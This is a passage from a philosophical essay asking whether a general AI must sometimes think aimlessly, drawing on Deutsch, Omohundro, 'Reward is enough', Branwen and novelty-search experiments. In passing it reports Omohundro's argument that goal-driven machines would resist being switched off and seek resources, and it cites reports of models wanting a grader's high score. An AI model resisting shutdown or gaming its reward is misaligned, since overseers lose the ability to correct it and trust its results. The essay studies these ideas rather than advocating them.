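That last step is doubtful. Engineers train LLMs in just this way, so if Greg Brockman is right that GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI, Deutsch is wrong. Deutsch could side with Goertzel, who saw no creative spark in Astra. But his own account of human origins also counts against him. He points out that early humans went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, so natural selection can't have favoured creativity for the inventions it led to. He thinks selection favoured people who could preserve their culture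 by imitating their elders, which took creativity.

If that is right, pressure to imitate produced minds that could do much more than imitate. Training a model to predict human text also pressures it to imitate, and might likewise give it abilities beyond imitation. Deutsch might answer that nobody can copy fire-making without understanding it, whereas a program can predict words without understanding them. That may be true of some words, but it is less obviously true of the last line of a proof.

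Deutsch allows that an AGI may be completely deterministic, and he doesn't attribute its freedom to chance. An AGI that used random numbers would still be an AGI if someone replaced them with numbers from a fixed calculation that only look random. Its choices would be hard to predict without running it, as is true of a chess program. But a programmer can be sure that a chess program will never take an interest in Kafka, while nobody could prove from an AGI's starting state what it would never think.

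Simple systems can be unpredictable in much the same way without thinking at all. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on or off according to fixed rules based on the states of neighbouring cells. No general method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

Deutsch's argument also supports the freedom to change goals, which is different from aimlessness. A chess player who gives up a win for an interesting position has exchanged one aim for another, and she may have to think harder than before. An AGI with this freedom might change its goals often and never be without one, or it might choose chess and stick with it.

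His argument comes closer to aimlessness when a goal changes. The thought that first tempts the player away from winning can't be a means of winning, though it may serve a wider aim, such as enjoying the afternoon. The AGI can revise its wider aims too, but a thinker can judge each goal by the others as long as it doesn't reconsider them all at once, so none of its thoughts has to be without a goal. For example, someone who sits down to decide whether she still wants to be a lawyer is thinking with a purpose, even if she ends up resigning.

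If Deutsch is right, nobody could guarantee in advance that an AGI would never daydream. That would require proving that certain thoughts will never occur, which Deutsch thinks is impossible without running the program.

### Thinking for its own sake

In *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017), Venkatesh Rao defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, and interesting thoughts as those that are enjoyable to think. Human thinking is therefore autotelic, or done for its own sake, like running for someone who loves to run. Rao treats curiosity as an appetite that returns after it has been satisfied. He contrasts this with a sea creature, an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that uses its brain when young to find a rock to live on and then eats the brain. An intelligence that thought only to get things done would have a similar reason to stop thinking once it had done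 them.

Rao accepts that thinking probably evolved to be pleasurable because exploration was useful. He compares it to sex and eating, which people mostly do for pleasure, whatever function that pleasure serves. People who do something for pleasure can take it well beyond what evolution selected it for, and number theory might be an example.

Rao defines intelligence so that a machine that never enjoyed thinking would not be intelligent, however many problems it solved. We can't infer from this definition what such a machine could do, and Rao grants that a purely functional intelligence might solve very complex problems. He treats building a machine that thinks for pleasure as a project for someone to take on. Thinking for pleasure can have a clear aim, as painting for pleasure can, and Rao doesn't equate enjoyment with aimlessness.

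### The argument in premises

None of these writers sets out the reproduction claim as a formal argument, though Gelernter comes close. An argument that an AGI must think aimlessly would need roughly these premises.

1. People can come up with valuable ideas that nobody specified in advance.
2. They can do so only because some of their thinking serves no goal they have at that moment.
3. Any mind that can come up with such ideas must do it in the way people do.
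4. An AGI could come up with such ideas, since otherwise it would not match human intelligence.

If all four are true, then some of an AGI's thinking must serve no goal it has at that moment.

Few would dispute that people have original ideas, but it is a little less clear how original an AGI has to be. Hendrycks and colleagues require it to match a well-educated adult. Most well-educated adults never have an idea as original as the benzene ring, but they do make jokes and find their own solutions to everyday problems. Premise 4 is therefore reasonable if the standard of originality is modest.

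Premise 2 is much weaker, because of the word "only". Gelernter's conclusion depends on that word, and the diaries count against it. The diaries are consistent with a more cautious claim, that aimless thinking contributes to some ideas, but this claim is too weak to support the conclusion. If most human ideas come to people who are working on the problem, a machine could get its ideas that way and do without the rest.

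Deutsch would replace premise 2 with the claim that people have new ideas only because no fixed goal limits what they can think about. This claim is more plausible, but it leads to a different conclusion, that an AGI would have to be free to revise its goals. An AGI could do that without ever letting its mind wander.

Gelernter makes premise 3 true by definition. He follows the philosopher Paul Ziff in holding that "intelligence" can only mean human-like intelligence. He compares a new form of intelligence to a new flavour of chocolate, which would either taste like chocolate and not be new, or taste different and not be chocolate. One could accept this definition and still ask whether a machine might do everything that people use their intelligence for. He also applies the definition loosely, since he is willing to count a zombie as artificial intelligence even though having no experiences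 is a large departure from being human. If a machine can lack consciousness and still be human-like enough to count as intelligent, he needs a further argument to show that it can't also lack daydreams.

Deutsch argues for a version of premise 3. He thinks every thinking thing must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, because the only way to do it is by guessing and criticising. But this describes human thinking at a very general level. A chemist who works through a hundred candidate structures in order is guessing and criticising, and so is one who sees the answer in a dream and checks it the next morning. Premise 2 is about something much more specific, letting one's thoughts drift. The argument works only if "the way people do it" means the same thing in both premises, and Deutsch and Gelernter mean different things by it.

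### What engineers would have to copy

In some cases premise 3 needs no argument, because the machine's design ensures that it has ideas the way humans do. Whether it does depends on how engineers recreate human intelligence. They might copy the brain, copy the way a mind is organised, match what people can do, or train a system on what people have written.

If a computer simulated one person's brain in enough detail to reproduce everything it does, the simulation would daydream if the person did. This would be true whether or not daydreaming is useful, because the simulation would reproduce all of the person's traits, including any fear of spiders. Deutsch holds that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so in his view such a simulation is possible in principle.

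The claim that recreating human intelligence recreates its aimless thinking is very strong here, but it depends on two conditions. If Gelernter is right that brain and body produce emotions together, the copy would need a simulated body before its mind wandered exactly as the original's did. Someone would also have to leave the copy running, because if it ran for only ten seconds at a time to check figures, it would have little chance to drift.

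Engineers might instead copy a mind's functional organisation, meaning what its parts do and how they affect one another, without copying its neurons. Simon's queue of goals and system of interruptions are an early sketch of such an organisation. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) developed a similar idea, arguing that emotions arise from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when the real or imagined fulfilment of one motive disturbs the processes that serve another. In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) added that people have several independent motives, so a single goal from which all the others derive can't explain their behaviour.

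A machine with this organisation would probably have stray thoughts even if nobody designed it to. Whether it would have aimless ones depends on why human minds wander and how much of the human mind the engineers copy. They couldn't leave wandering out if it is an unavoidable by-product of imagination, but they could if it comes from tiredness, because computers don't get tired.

Aimless thinking might also come from having too many needs and only one stream of attention. Simon thought the human brain does roughly one thing at a time, which is why one need has to interrupt another. A machine with plenty of hardware could perhaps give each goal a separate process and avoid most interruptions. Simon doubted that any mind could avoid them all, because parts that depend on one another need a coordinator, which he thought would have to handle things one at a time.

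Most current definitions of AGI require only that a machine match human abilities, which doesn't imply that it would also think aimlessly. A pocket calculator multiplies at least as well as an accountant without getting bored. To show that AGI must think aimlessly, someone would have to show that no other process could produce the same range of original work. Campbell's blind variation and Popper's conjectures are the best candidates for something every original mind needs, and a machine can produce both by deliberate search.

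If a machine has to pass for a person over weeks of conversation, someone will eventually ask what it was thinking about on the way to work, and it will need a convincing answer. But it could make one up when asked, without having thought about anything on the way.

LLMs learn from human writing, and most published writing is finished work. A proof in a journal, for example, leaves out the aimless thinking its author did along the way. But people have also written diaries, rambling letters and novels that follow a character's wandering thoughts, and Gelernter considers Kafka's transcription of dreams accurate enough to serve as a guide to how dreams work. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn something about how one thought leads to another. This training resembles Gelernter's suggestion for simulating emotion, except that the model imitates many people instead of one.

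An LLM may therefore be able to write a convincing daydream without being inclined to daydream. When it continues a dreamlike story at a user's request, it drifts because the task calls for it. It may also reach a comparison differently from the poet, producing "a summer's day" because its training text included many sonnets. After learning from human text, a model usually gets further training, which can encourage or discourage digressions. If asked for the guests at the birthday party, one model might add a couplet about Ben the cat, while another that had learned from the same text might list only the names.

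## Must a machine do only what serves its goals?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of L. F. Menabrea's article *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, along with her own notes. In the notes she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine, remarking that it could not originate anything. Its "province", she wrote, was to help people make use of what they already knew. She did expect it to influence science indirectly, because rearranging formulas to suit the engine would show them in a new light, but presumably the new ideas would come to the people doing the rearranging.

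Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people overlook this because they assume anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

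The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* argues that it was odd for Turing to replace the question of whether a machine can originate anything with whether it can surprise him. The criticism is fair, because things can surprise people without originating anything, as the weather does. Turing expected critics to say that his surprise was a creative act of his own and no credit to the machine.

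Turing's other reply is better. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with a reward signal that makes the machine more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. The teacher would know little about what was going on inside the pupil, which makes it seem strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

Turing also wondered whether a machine could keep having ideas after people stopped supplying them. He thought most minds respond to an idea with, on average, less than one idea of their own and then fall quiet, while a few respond with a whole theory. He had no proof that a machine could be like those few.

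Even if a machine could originate ideas, all of them might still be means to an end. A pupil, for example, can be very inventive while caring only about the teacher's praise. People who now argue that machines do only what serves their goals mostly accept that machines can originate ideas, and explain that new ideas help a machine reach its goals.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also turn the definition into a number. The agent and an environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An agent's intelligence is the sum, over every environment that a computer could simulate, of

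2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in one complicated environment and is useless in the rest.

Legg and Hutter grant that something might be intelligent in an abstract way without having any objective. They include a goal in their definition because, without one, nobody could observe the intelligence and it would make no practical difference. That is a good reason to measure intelligence by goals, but it doesn't show that an intelligent agent does only what serves its goals.

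Their formula does not penalize idle thought. It counts only rewards and puts no limits on how an agent works inside. Because the agent and the environment take turns, the agent can think for as long as it likes before it moves. A chess player who made up limericks between moves would score the same as one who didn't, provided she made the same moves.

Some definitions of intelligence don't mention goals. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. But a system that is always short of resources may have even less capacity to spare for seemingly purposeless creativity, such as writing limericks.

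### Creativity as a means

Decision theory adds an account of how a rational agent chooses. The agent works out the expected utility of each action *a* it could take:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

U(o) is how much the agent values an outcome *o*, and P(o | a) is how likely it thinks that outcome is if it takes action *a*. The sum covers all possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

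The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argued that any AI able to improve itself will end up choosing as if it were maximising expected utility, however its designers first built it. He gives the example of someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. She could drive round all day, burning petrol, and think each leg an improvement. According to a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, an agent that is not vulnerable to such losses must behave as if it were maximising expected utility.

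Animals keep some of these weaknesses because evolution removes only the ones that cause trouble in practice. When Omohundro was young, a bird attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. A self-improving machine would look for its weaknesses and remove them before they cause trouble.

It would also think and remember only when doing so served its goals. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), Omohundro treats thinking as an action like any other, so the machine stops thinking when doing something else has a higher expected utility. Similarly, he says it keeps a memory only if that memory will help with later decisions, so it would have no reason to remember even a pleasant experience that could never happen again.

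Omohundro nevertheless expects such machines to be creative. He derives four "drives", tendencies that a machine will have under nearly any goal unless its designers choose a goal that counteracts them. A chess machine will resist being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off. It will also try to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The fourth drive is creativity, the search for new subgoals that raise expected utility. His paper *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists concepts, algorithms, theorems and devices among the products of this drive, and in the Singularity Summit talk he adds that music, love and poetry can also arise from it.

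A chess machine might look for theorems because they could speed up its search for good moves. It is harder to see why it would write poetry. It might write love poems to charm someone into lending it a bigger computer, but Omohundro doesn't say what else it would use them for. If that were its only reason to write poems, it would stop once it had the computer.

The formula allows another route, because it doesn't restrict what an agent may value. If an agent values an afternoon of doodling, then doodling has a high expected utility, and the agent can doodle for its own sake without breaking any rule of rational choice. Every agent has to value something for its own sake, or its other actions would have no goal to serve. Omohundro expects self-improving machines to protect their utility functions from change, so by his argument the doodling agent has a reason to keep its habit.

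Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind make the most ambitious version of the claim in *Reward is enough* (2021). They propose that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They imagine a machine that gets one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about the tides, persuade people to help, invent new tools or even set up a company, so nobody would need to give it a separate goal for each skill.

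Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play the board game Go. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between, and it discovered new openings and surprising formations of stones. Their evidence on creativity in general is much weaker, since they only include creativity in a list of further abilities that they encourage readers to think about.

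Their hypothesis would explain why a machine acquires the abilities that its environment demands, but it doesn't rule out habits that the environment doesn't demand, such as humming in the case of the pebble collector.

Silver and colleagues do point out a drawback of idle thought that is absent from Legg and Hutter's setup, where the agent and its environment take turns. In the real world, things keep happening while an agent thinks, and a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. Idle thought is much less risky when there are no lions nearby.

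### Why a robot cat would not play

Gwern Branwen's *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* builds on the idea that reward is enough. He accepts that play is practice, but says that kittens need it only because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten's skull or encode everything the adult has learned in the cat genome. Each generation therefore has to learn how to be a cat for itself.

A robot cat has no such problem. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and an engineer can copy the weights of a skilled robot into every new one. Each new body differs a little, so the network needs only a small adjustment. Engineers can train it in many different simulated bodies and worlds until it can adapt quickly to a new body, including a real one. Branwen says that robots trained this way adapt within seconds or minutes, whereas a newborn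 kitten takes at least half a year to become a competent cat.

If that didn't work, the robots could pool their experience. People can share only what they can put into words, which is a small part of what they know. A thousand robot cats could exchange complete recordings of what they had seen and done, and each could learn from the others' mistakes.

Branwen explains curiosity in much the same way. It benefits a creature only if the creature has something new to learn, can use what it learns, remembers it, and lives long enough to gain more than it lost by exploring. Plants are never curious. A fleet of robots might meet so many situations by accident that it would need hardly any curiosity, and it could learn still more from the vast amount of video of people doing foolish things.

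If a fleet did have to explore, he thinks the best method might look like the opposite of curiosity. In posterior sampling, each agent picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it is given the evidence, and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. Suppose 100 robots are looking for water, and the evidence gives a 70 percent chance that it lies to the north and 30 percent to the south. About 70 robots will go north and 30 south, and none will question its direction. Some may never come back, but the fleet will learn where the water is.

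He argues more briefly that a machine would not need to sleep for any of three purposes that sleep may serve in animals. Dreams may improve an animal's model of the world, but a machine could improve its model on other computers while it stayed awake. Sleep may help animals practise movements, but a network could do this once, during training. Or it may stop the connections between brain cells from growing too strong, but a programmer can prevent that in an artificial network with a simple limit on the weights.

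The argument about play is convincing for skills that some machine already has, although some network had to learn to pounce by exploring before anyone could copy the skill. Machines can't copy skills or knowledge that nobody has yet. Before someone proves a theorem, for example, no brain or recording contains the proof. A fleet of machines could search for it in a disciplined way, as the robots searched for water, but they would still have to try ideas that came to nothing.

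The essay's title also says only that AIs *may not need* sleep or play, and people do many things they don't need to do. To reach the pure-purpose claim, Branwen relies on the further idea that a network learns whatever helps it gain reward and nothing else.

### What is it worth to find out?

Branwen also says that an ideal explorer would place no value on information in itself. For example, suppose a machine can choose between two options. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. The unknown one has a 1/3 chance of always giving 1 and otherwise always gives 0, and one try is enough to find out which.

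If the machine has one try left, it should stay with the known option, because 0.5 is more than the 1/3 it can expect from the unknown one. With more tries left, it can use what it learns. If the unknown option turns out to pay 1, the machine keeps choosing it, and if not, it goes back to the known one. With *n* tries left, staying with the known option brings in n/2. Trying the unknown one first brings in, on average,

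(1/3) × n + (2/3) × (n − 1)/2 = (2n − 1)/3

| Tries left | Expected total from staying with the known option | Expected total from trying the unknown one first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.33 |

Exploring lowers the machine's reward by 1/6 on average on the first try and raises it by 1/6 on average on each later try, so the overall gain with n tries left is (n − 2)/6. The machine therefore explores when it has three or more tries left, while with two left exploring makes no difference to its average reward.

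The machine gives up a sure 0.5 only because what it learns may help it on later tries. An observer might call this curiosity, but it is wholly instrumental. On its last try, the machine wouldn't give up any reward just to learn what the unknown option yields.

The benefits of exploring can take much longer to appear. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 point per round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90. The explorer doesn't catch up until round 640, so someone who watched only the first few hundred rounds could easily conclude that it was wasting time.

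Suppose a second machine enjoys finding things out, and that the enjoyment is worth 0.2 to it. With one try left, the unknown option is worth 0.33 + 0.2, or 0.53, so this machine chooses it, even though it can't use what it learns. It behaves like the volunteers who paid to learn the result of a lottery early. Both machines maximise expected utility, and with three or more tries left they make the same choice. An observer can tell them apart only by watching what they do once the information is no longer useful.

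Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks people are like the second machine. Like Rao, he holds that exploring was useful to our ancestors and that we now do it for its own sake, but he warns against assuming that every intelligence must feel the same way. Every agent has to divide its time between looking for something better and using the best thing it has found, but boredom is only one way to do that.

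His example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Early on, it would search hard for better ways to make them. As improvements became harder to find, it would search less, and in the end it would use the best known method over and over without ever tiring of the repetition.

Geana, Wilson and colleagues write in *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* that an adaptive organism should value information independently of immediate reward, and that curiosity and boredom may signal this value. This is mostly compatible with valuing information only as a means to a goal, since the information may bring reward later. The machine with ten tries left also accepts a worse immediate prospect to learn something. Curiosity could lead an animal to make the same trade without calculating it.

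The calculation was easy here because the machine had the odds, a one in three chance that the unknown option would yield 1. Where it couldn't work out the odds, a built-in preference for novelty might serve it better, as it seems to serve children. Branwen would answer that a network can learn in training when exploring tends to be worthwhile, and so needs neither the calculation nor the preference. That may well be possible, but a network that had learned to look into odd questions without knowing what any of them was for would be quite hard to tell from a curious one.

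### Rules, rewards and goals

Following rules is different from pursuing a goal, as the roulette wheel example showed, but the pure-purpose claim gets some of its appeal from the thought that a computer only follows its program. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behaviour, such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The man doesn't squeak in order to obey that law, even if it predicts the squeak perfectly.

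A program determines what a computer does, but it need not give the computer a goal. Legg and Hutter allow an agent to be an algorithm that recites the digits of the square root of *e*, a mathematical constant, whatever its environment does. That agent follows its rules exactly without trying to achieve anything. Turing thought that most of the programs we could put into a machine would make it do things that made no sense to us at all. So if a machine has goals, they come from its particular program or training.

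Training doesn't guarantee them either. When a network does something that earns reward, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make that behaviour more likely. The network doesn't need to have feelings about the reward, as Turing said of his child machine, or even to know that the reward exists. A person can know that heroin would be intensely pleasurable and avoid it for that reason, even though pleasure did much to shape her habits.

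The procedure can also strengthen behaviour that did not help produce the reward. If a robot happens to tap the table before several successful attempts to pick up a cup, the training may reinforce the tapping along with the grasp. The robot may then go on tapping for years if doing so does not reduce its reward. The habit came from the pursuit of reward but serves no goal. A language model could develop a tendency to write couplets about cats in the same way.

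Some networks may come to want the reward itself, or something close to it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports signs that existing models have motives of this sort. It discusses, for instance, an AI that wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score. So we have to study a trained network to find out whether it pursues its reward.

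Branwen's view that useless abilities don't emerge is most plausible for abilities that use a lot of resources. If engineers reward short answers, the couplets will probably disappear, and a machine that had to pay for its own computing time would have a reason to daydream less. Competition between machines might have the same effect. But the pressure is weaker when an ability uses fewer resources, and training that doesn't penalise a few stray thoughts puts no pressure on the network to lose them.

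### Does everything maximise something?

A defender of the pure-purpose claim could reply that the tapping robot does have a goal, which is to tap. The same reply can be made about any behaviour because, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, any behaviour maximises some reward if the reward is chosen to fit. For example, the woman who doodled a snail during a telephone call maximised her utility if drawing exactly that snail at exactly that moment has a value of 1 and everything else has a value of 0.

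The claim that a machine does only what maximises its utility doesn't rule out daydreaming, because anyone who makes the claim can count daydreaming among the machine's goals. Even a stone maximises utility if we assign the most utility to its lying where it is, so we can't learn anything about minds from the claim.

Herbert Roitblat made a similar complaint about *Reward is enough* in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He called its thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and said the paper repeatedly asserted that reward is enough because the solutions we observe are consistent with it. This is a little harsh, because Silver and colleagues say they mean something stronger that could turn out to be false. They claim that a simple reward chosen in advance, such as a point for each pebble, would lead to general intelligence in a rich enough world. But they offer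 few tests of this claim, and slides for a course at McGill University describe the paper as a thought experiment.

Slides from McGill University (2022) also describe the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Even if that is true of all goals, it doesn't follow that everything an agent does has one.

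The claim that a machine does only what serves its goals means something only if its defenders name the goal before they look at the behaviour. They might say, for instance, that a machine's only goal is to maximise its payoff. If it then tries an unfamiliar option on its last turn, despite estimating a lower payoff from it, they are wrong.

The same difficulty comes up with people. In one online exchange about AI and human motives, a sceptic argued that people are not just utility maximisers, and that a large part of being human is enjoying the world through activities such as play and reading, which are very unlikely to bring any outside reward. The sceptic cited mid-twentieth-century experiments in which rats learned to navigate a maze without a food reward. A commenter replied that play has vital functions and that reading is a kind of exploring, but admitted that this would be very hard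 to falsify.

Another participant compared two theories of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts to increase its reward. In active inference, it acts to reduce its uncertainty and bring about the states it prefers. The participant thought experiments could show which theory better describes a particular human behaviour, but that neither theory is falsifiable as a whole. Designers could build an AI on active inference so that it didn't maximise utility in the usual sense, but the participant doubted this would make it any safer, because it would still seek resources and abilities useful for almost any goal.

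The sceptic asked what an AI that neither maximised nor minimised anything would look like, and wondered if it would be a cluster of computers doing calculations for no purpose. Nobody had a good answer. But a machine with goals would disprove the pure-purpose claim if it also did things that didn't serve them. The woman on the telephone wants to know when the party starts, and she finds out, but she also draws a snail while she talks.

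## Can original results come from a process that does not aim at them?

Pursuing a goal directly can be a poor way to reach it. For example, someone with a finger stuck in each end of a woven finger trap has to push both fingers further in to get free, because pulling tightens the trap. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that computer searches often fail for a similar reason. A search that rewards only progress towards its goal discards any step that seems to lead away from it, even if every solution depends on that step. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive, and propose ignoring it and rewarding whatever is new.

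Defenders of the pure-purpose claim explain a machine's new ideas as means to its goals. That explanation would be harder to maintain if a machine found a solution more reliably when its reward had nothing to do with the solution.

### Rewarding whatever is new

The method, called novelty search, is a form of artificial evolution. Lehman and Stanley tried it on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The method has six steps.

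1. Create a population of robots, each with a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movements.
2. Let each robot move for a fixed time and record its behaviour. In the maze, the record is just the place where the robot ends up.
3. Score each robot by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Add a behaviour to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
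5. Breed from the robots with the highest scores, making small random changes to their networks and occasionally adding a neuron or a connection.
6. Go back to step 2.

The novelty score of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the most similar behaviour on record, μ₂ is the next most similar, and so on. The researchers choose k by experiment. In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between two end points. If k is 2, a robot that stops 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours scores (9 + 16)/2, or 12.5, while one stuck in a crowded corner, 1 unit from both of its nearest neighbours, scores 1.

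The score does not depend on where the goal is. The robots have sensors that show its direction, but they get no points for following them. The researchers check separately whether a robot has reached the goal, so they know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two other versions of the same algorithm. One rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, and the other scored them at random. The researchers ran each version 40 times in each of two mazes.

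| What the algorithm rewarded | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal, while the real route first leads away from it. Robots rewarded for getting closer to the goal ended up in these dead ends, and the reward worked no better than random scores. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that aimed at the goal.

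Other tests have had similar results. *Abandoning Objectives* also describes two-legged robots that walked further when evolution rewarded new ways of moving, including new ways of falling over, than when it rewarded distance. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports tests in an extremely deceptive maze, with 100 runs per method. Aiming at the goal never solved the maze, while novelty search solved it in 48 runs and a related method that rewards departures from predicted behaviour solved it in 67.

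One objection is that a closed maze has only so many places to stop, so a search for new ones will eventually reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley tested this by removing two of the outer walls of the hard maze. Robots could then earn high scores by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only 5 runs out of 100. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2 out of 100, but the experiment shows how much novelty search had depended on the walls.

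The designers also contribute when they decide what counts as behaviour. Recording where a robot stops is a good choice if the task is to get somewhere. When Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's distance from the goal, which can be the same for robots on opposite sides of the maze, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. But recording 200 positions along each robot's path did no noticeable harm, and sorting the end points into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower but still far better than aiming at the goal.

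Another valid objection is that novelty search does have a goal, namely novelty. Lehman and Stanley stress that their method maximises novelty and is not a random walk. A defender of the pure-purpose claim could name that goal in advance and predict the algorithm's choices from it. So the experiments show that a process can be better at solving a problem when its goal is something else, but not that a process without any goal can be inventive.

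### Breeding pictures without a target

Stanley got the idea for novelty search from Picbreeder, a website he helped create where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced 15 more by making random changes to the parents. Users could publish a picture they liked, and anyone else could breed from it. The site ran from 2008 until about 2016. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) draws on a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestors.

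*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Stanley started breeding from a picture on Picbreeder that looked like an alien's face. After a while he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like the wheels of a car. He soon had a picture of a car, though he had not been trying to make one. Most Picbreeder pictures arose in a similar way, from ancestors that looked like something else. According to Earle and colleagues, evolution fails to reproduce a Picbreeder picture when that picture is its only target.

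Each picture comes from its own small neural network, which takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined whether it matters how a network arrives at its picture. They took a network that draws a skull and trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The two skulls looked identical.

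The networks differed greatly inside. Each neuron responds to every position in the picture, so Kumar and colleagues could display its activity as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the later layers, while in the trained network it didn't appear until the last layer. Different neurons in the Picbreeder network also corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. Changing one weight in that network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, but similar changes to the trained network only distorted the picture.

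Kumar and colleagues call the tidy arrangement a "unified factored representation" and the messy one a "fractured entangled representation". They think the difference comes from the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before any looked like a skull, and some also had eyes and a mouth before then. Users had kept those features because they liked them, so the skull inherited an organised way of drawing faces. The other network was trained directly to produce the skull, and nothing in that training required it to learn symmetry first.

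This suggests that a system developed without a fixed goal may be better able to produce something new afterwards. There is some evidence for this beyond the skull example. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks of both kinds on one part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back towards the original. The rest of the picture deteriorated much less in the Picbreeder networks, provided that the variation suited the way the network had organised the picture.

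These are tiny networks that draw one picture each, however, and Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. Picbreeder differs from ordinary training not only in lacking a target but also in using networks that start small and grow, which may explain some of their tidiness. In an earlier experiment, networks that grew in the same way but evolved towards a target ended up with more neurons and connections than the Picbreeder originals. That suggests the target matters, although a larger network is not necessarily less tidy. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) finds that gradient descent can produce well-organised networks for Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of depths and patterns of connection.

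Training on far more data might have the same effect. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early LLM, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Its successor, GPT-4, could add up both. GPT-4 may have learned a single way to add, or enough separate tricks to cover both cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

### Somebody has to like the pictures

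The most serious doubt about Picbreeder as an example of purposeless creativity is that people chose the pictures. A user who picks the most face-like of 15 blobs has a short-term aim, even if she has no long-term goal. Without such choices, the random changes would have produced mostly more blobs.

Earle and colleagues tested how much the people mattered by replacing them with AI models that can interpret images. The models received a short description of the system but no target, and could follow their own preferences. They produced some striking pictures, but Earle and colleagues judged the human collection more evocative and more diverse, and noticed that people made bigger leaps. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the models reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament.

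The models' pictures were about as varied, by the team's numerical measures, as those from runs in which every choice was random. The models were somewhat better than the random runs at depicting recognisable objects. Making a quarter of the models' choices random added a little variety, but Earle and colleagues report that such noise somewhat reduced quality. When the timing of publication was left to the models, they published quickly and ended the session, so the team made them continue for 20 generations.

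Removing the target was therefore not enough to reproduce what people had done. Picbreeder needed users who could recognise a promising accident and were willing to change direction because of it. Novelty search replaces that judgement with a distance formula, which is easy to write for a robot in a maze but much harder for a picture or a theory. Campbell's account of blind variation in human thought likewise requires something to select among the variations.

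### Surprises from artificial evolution

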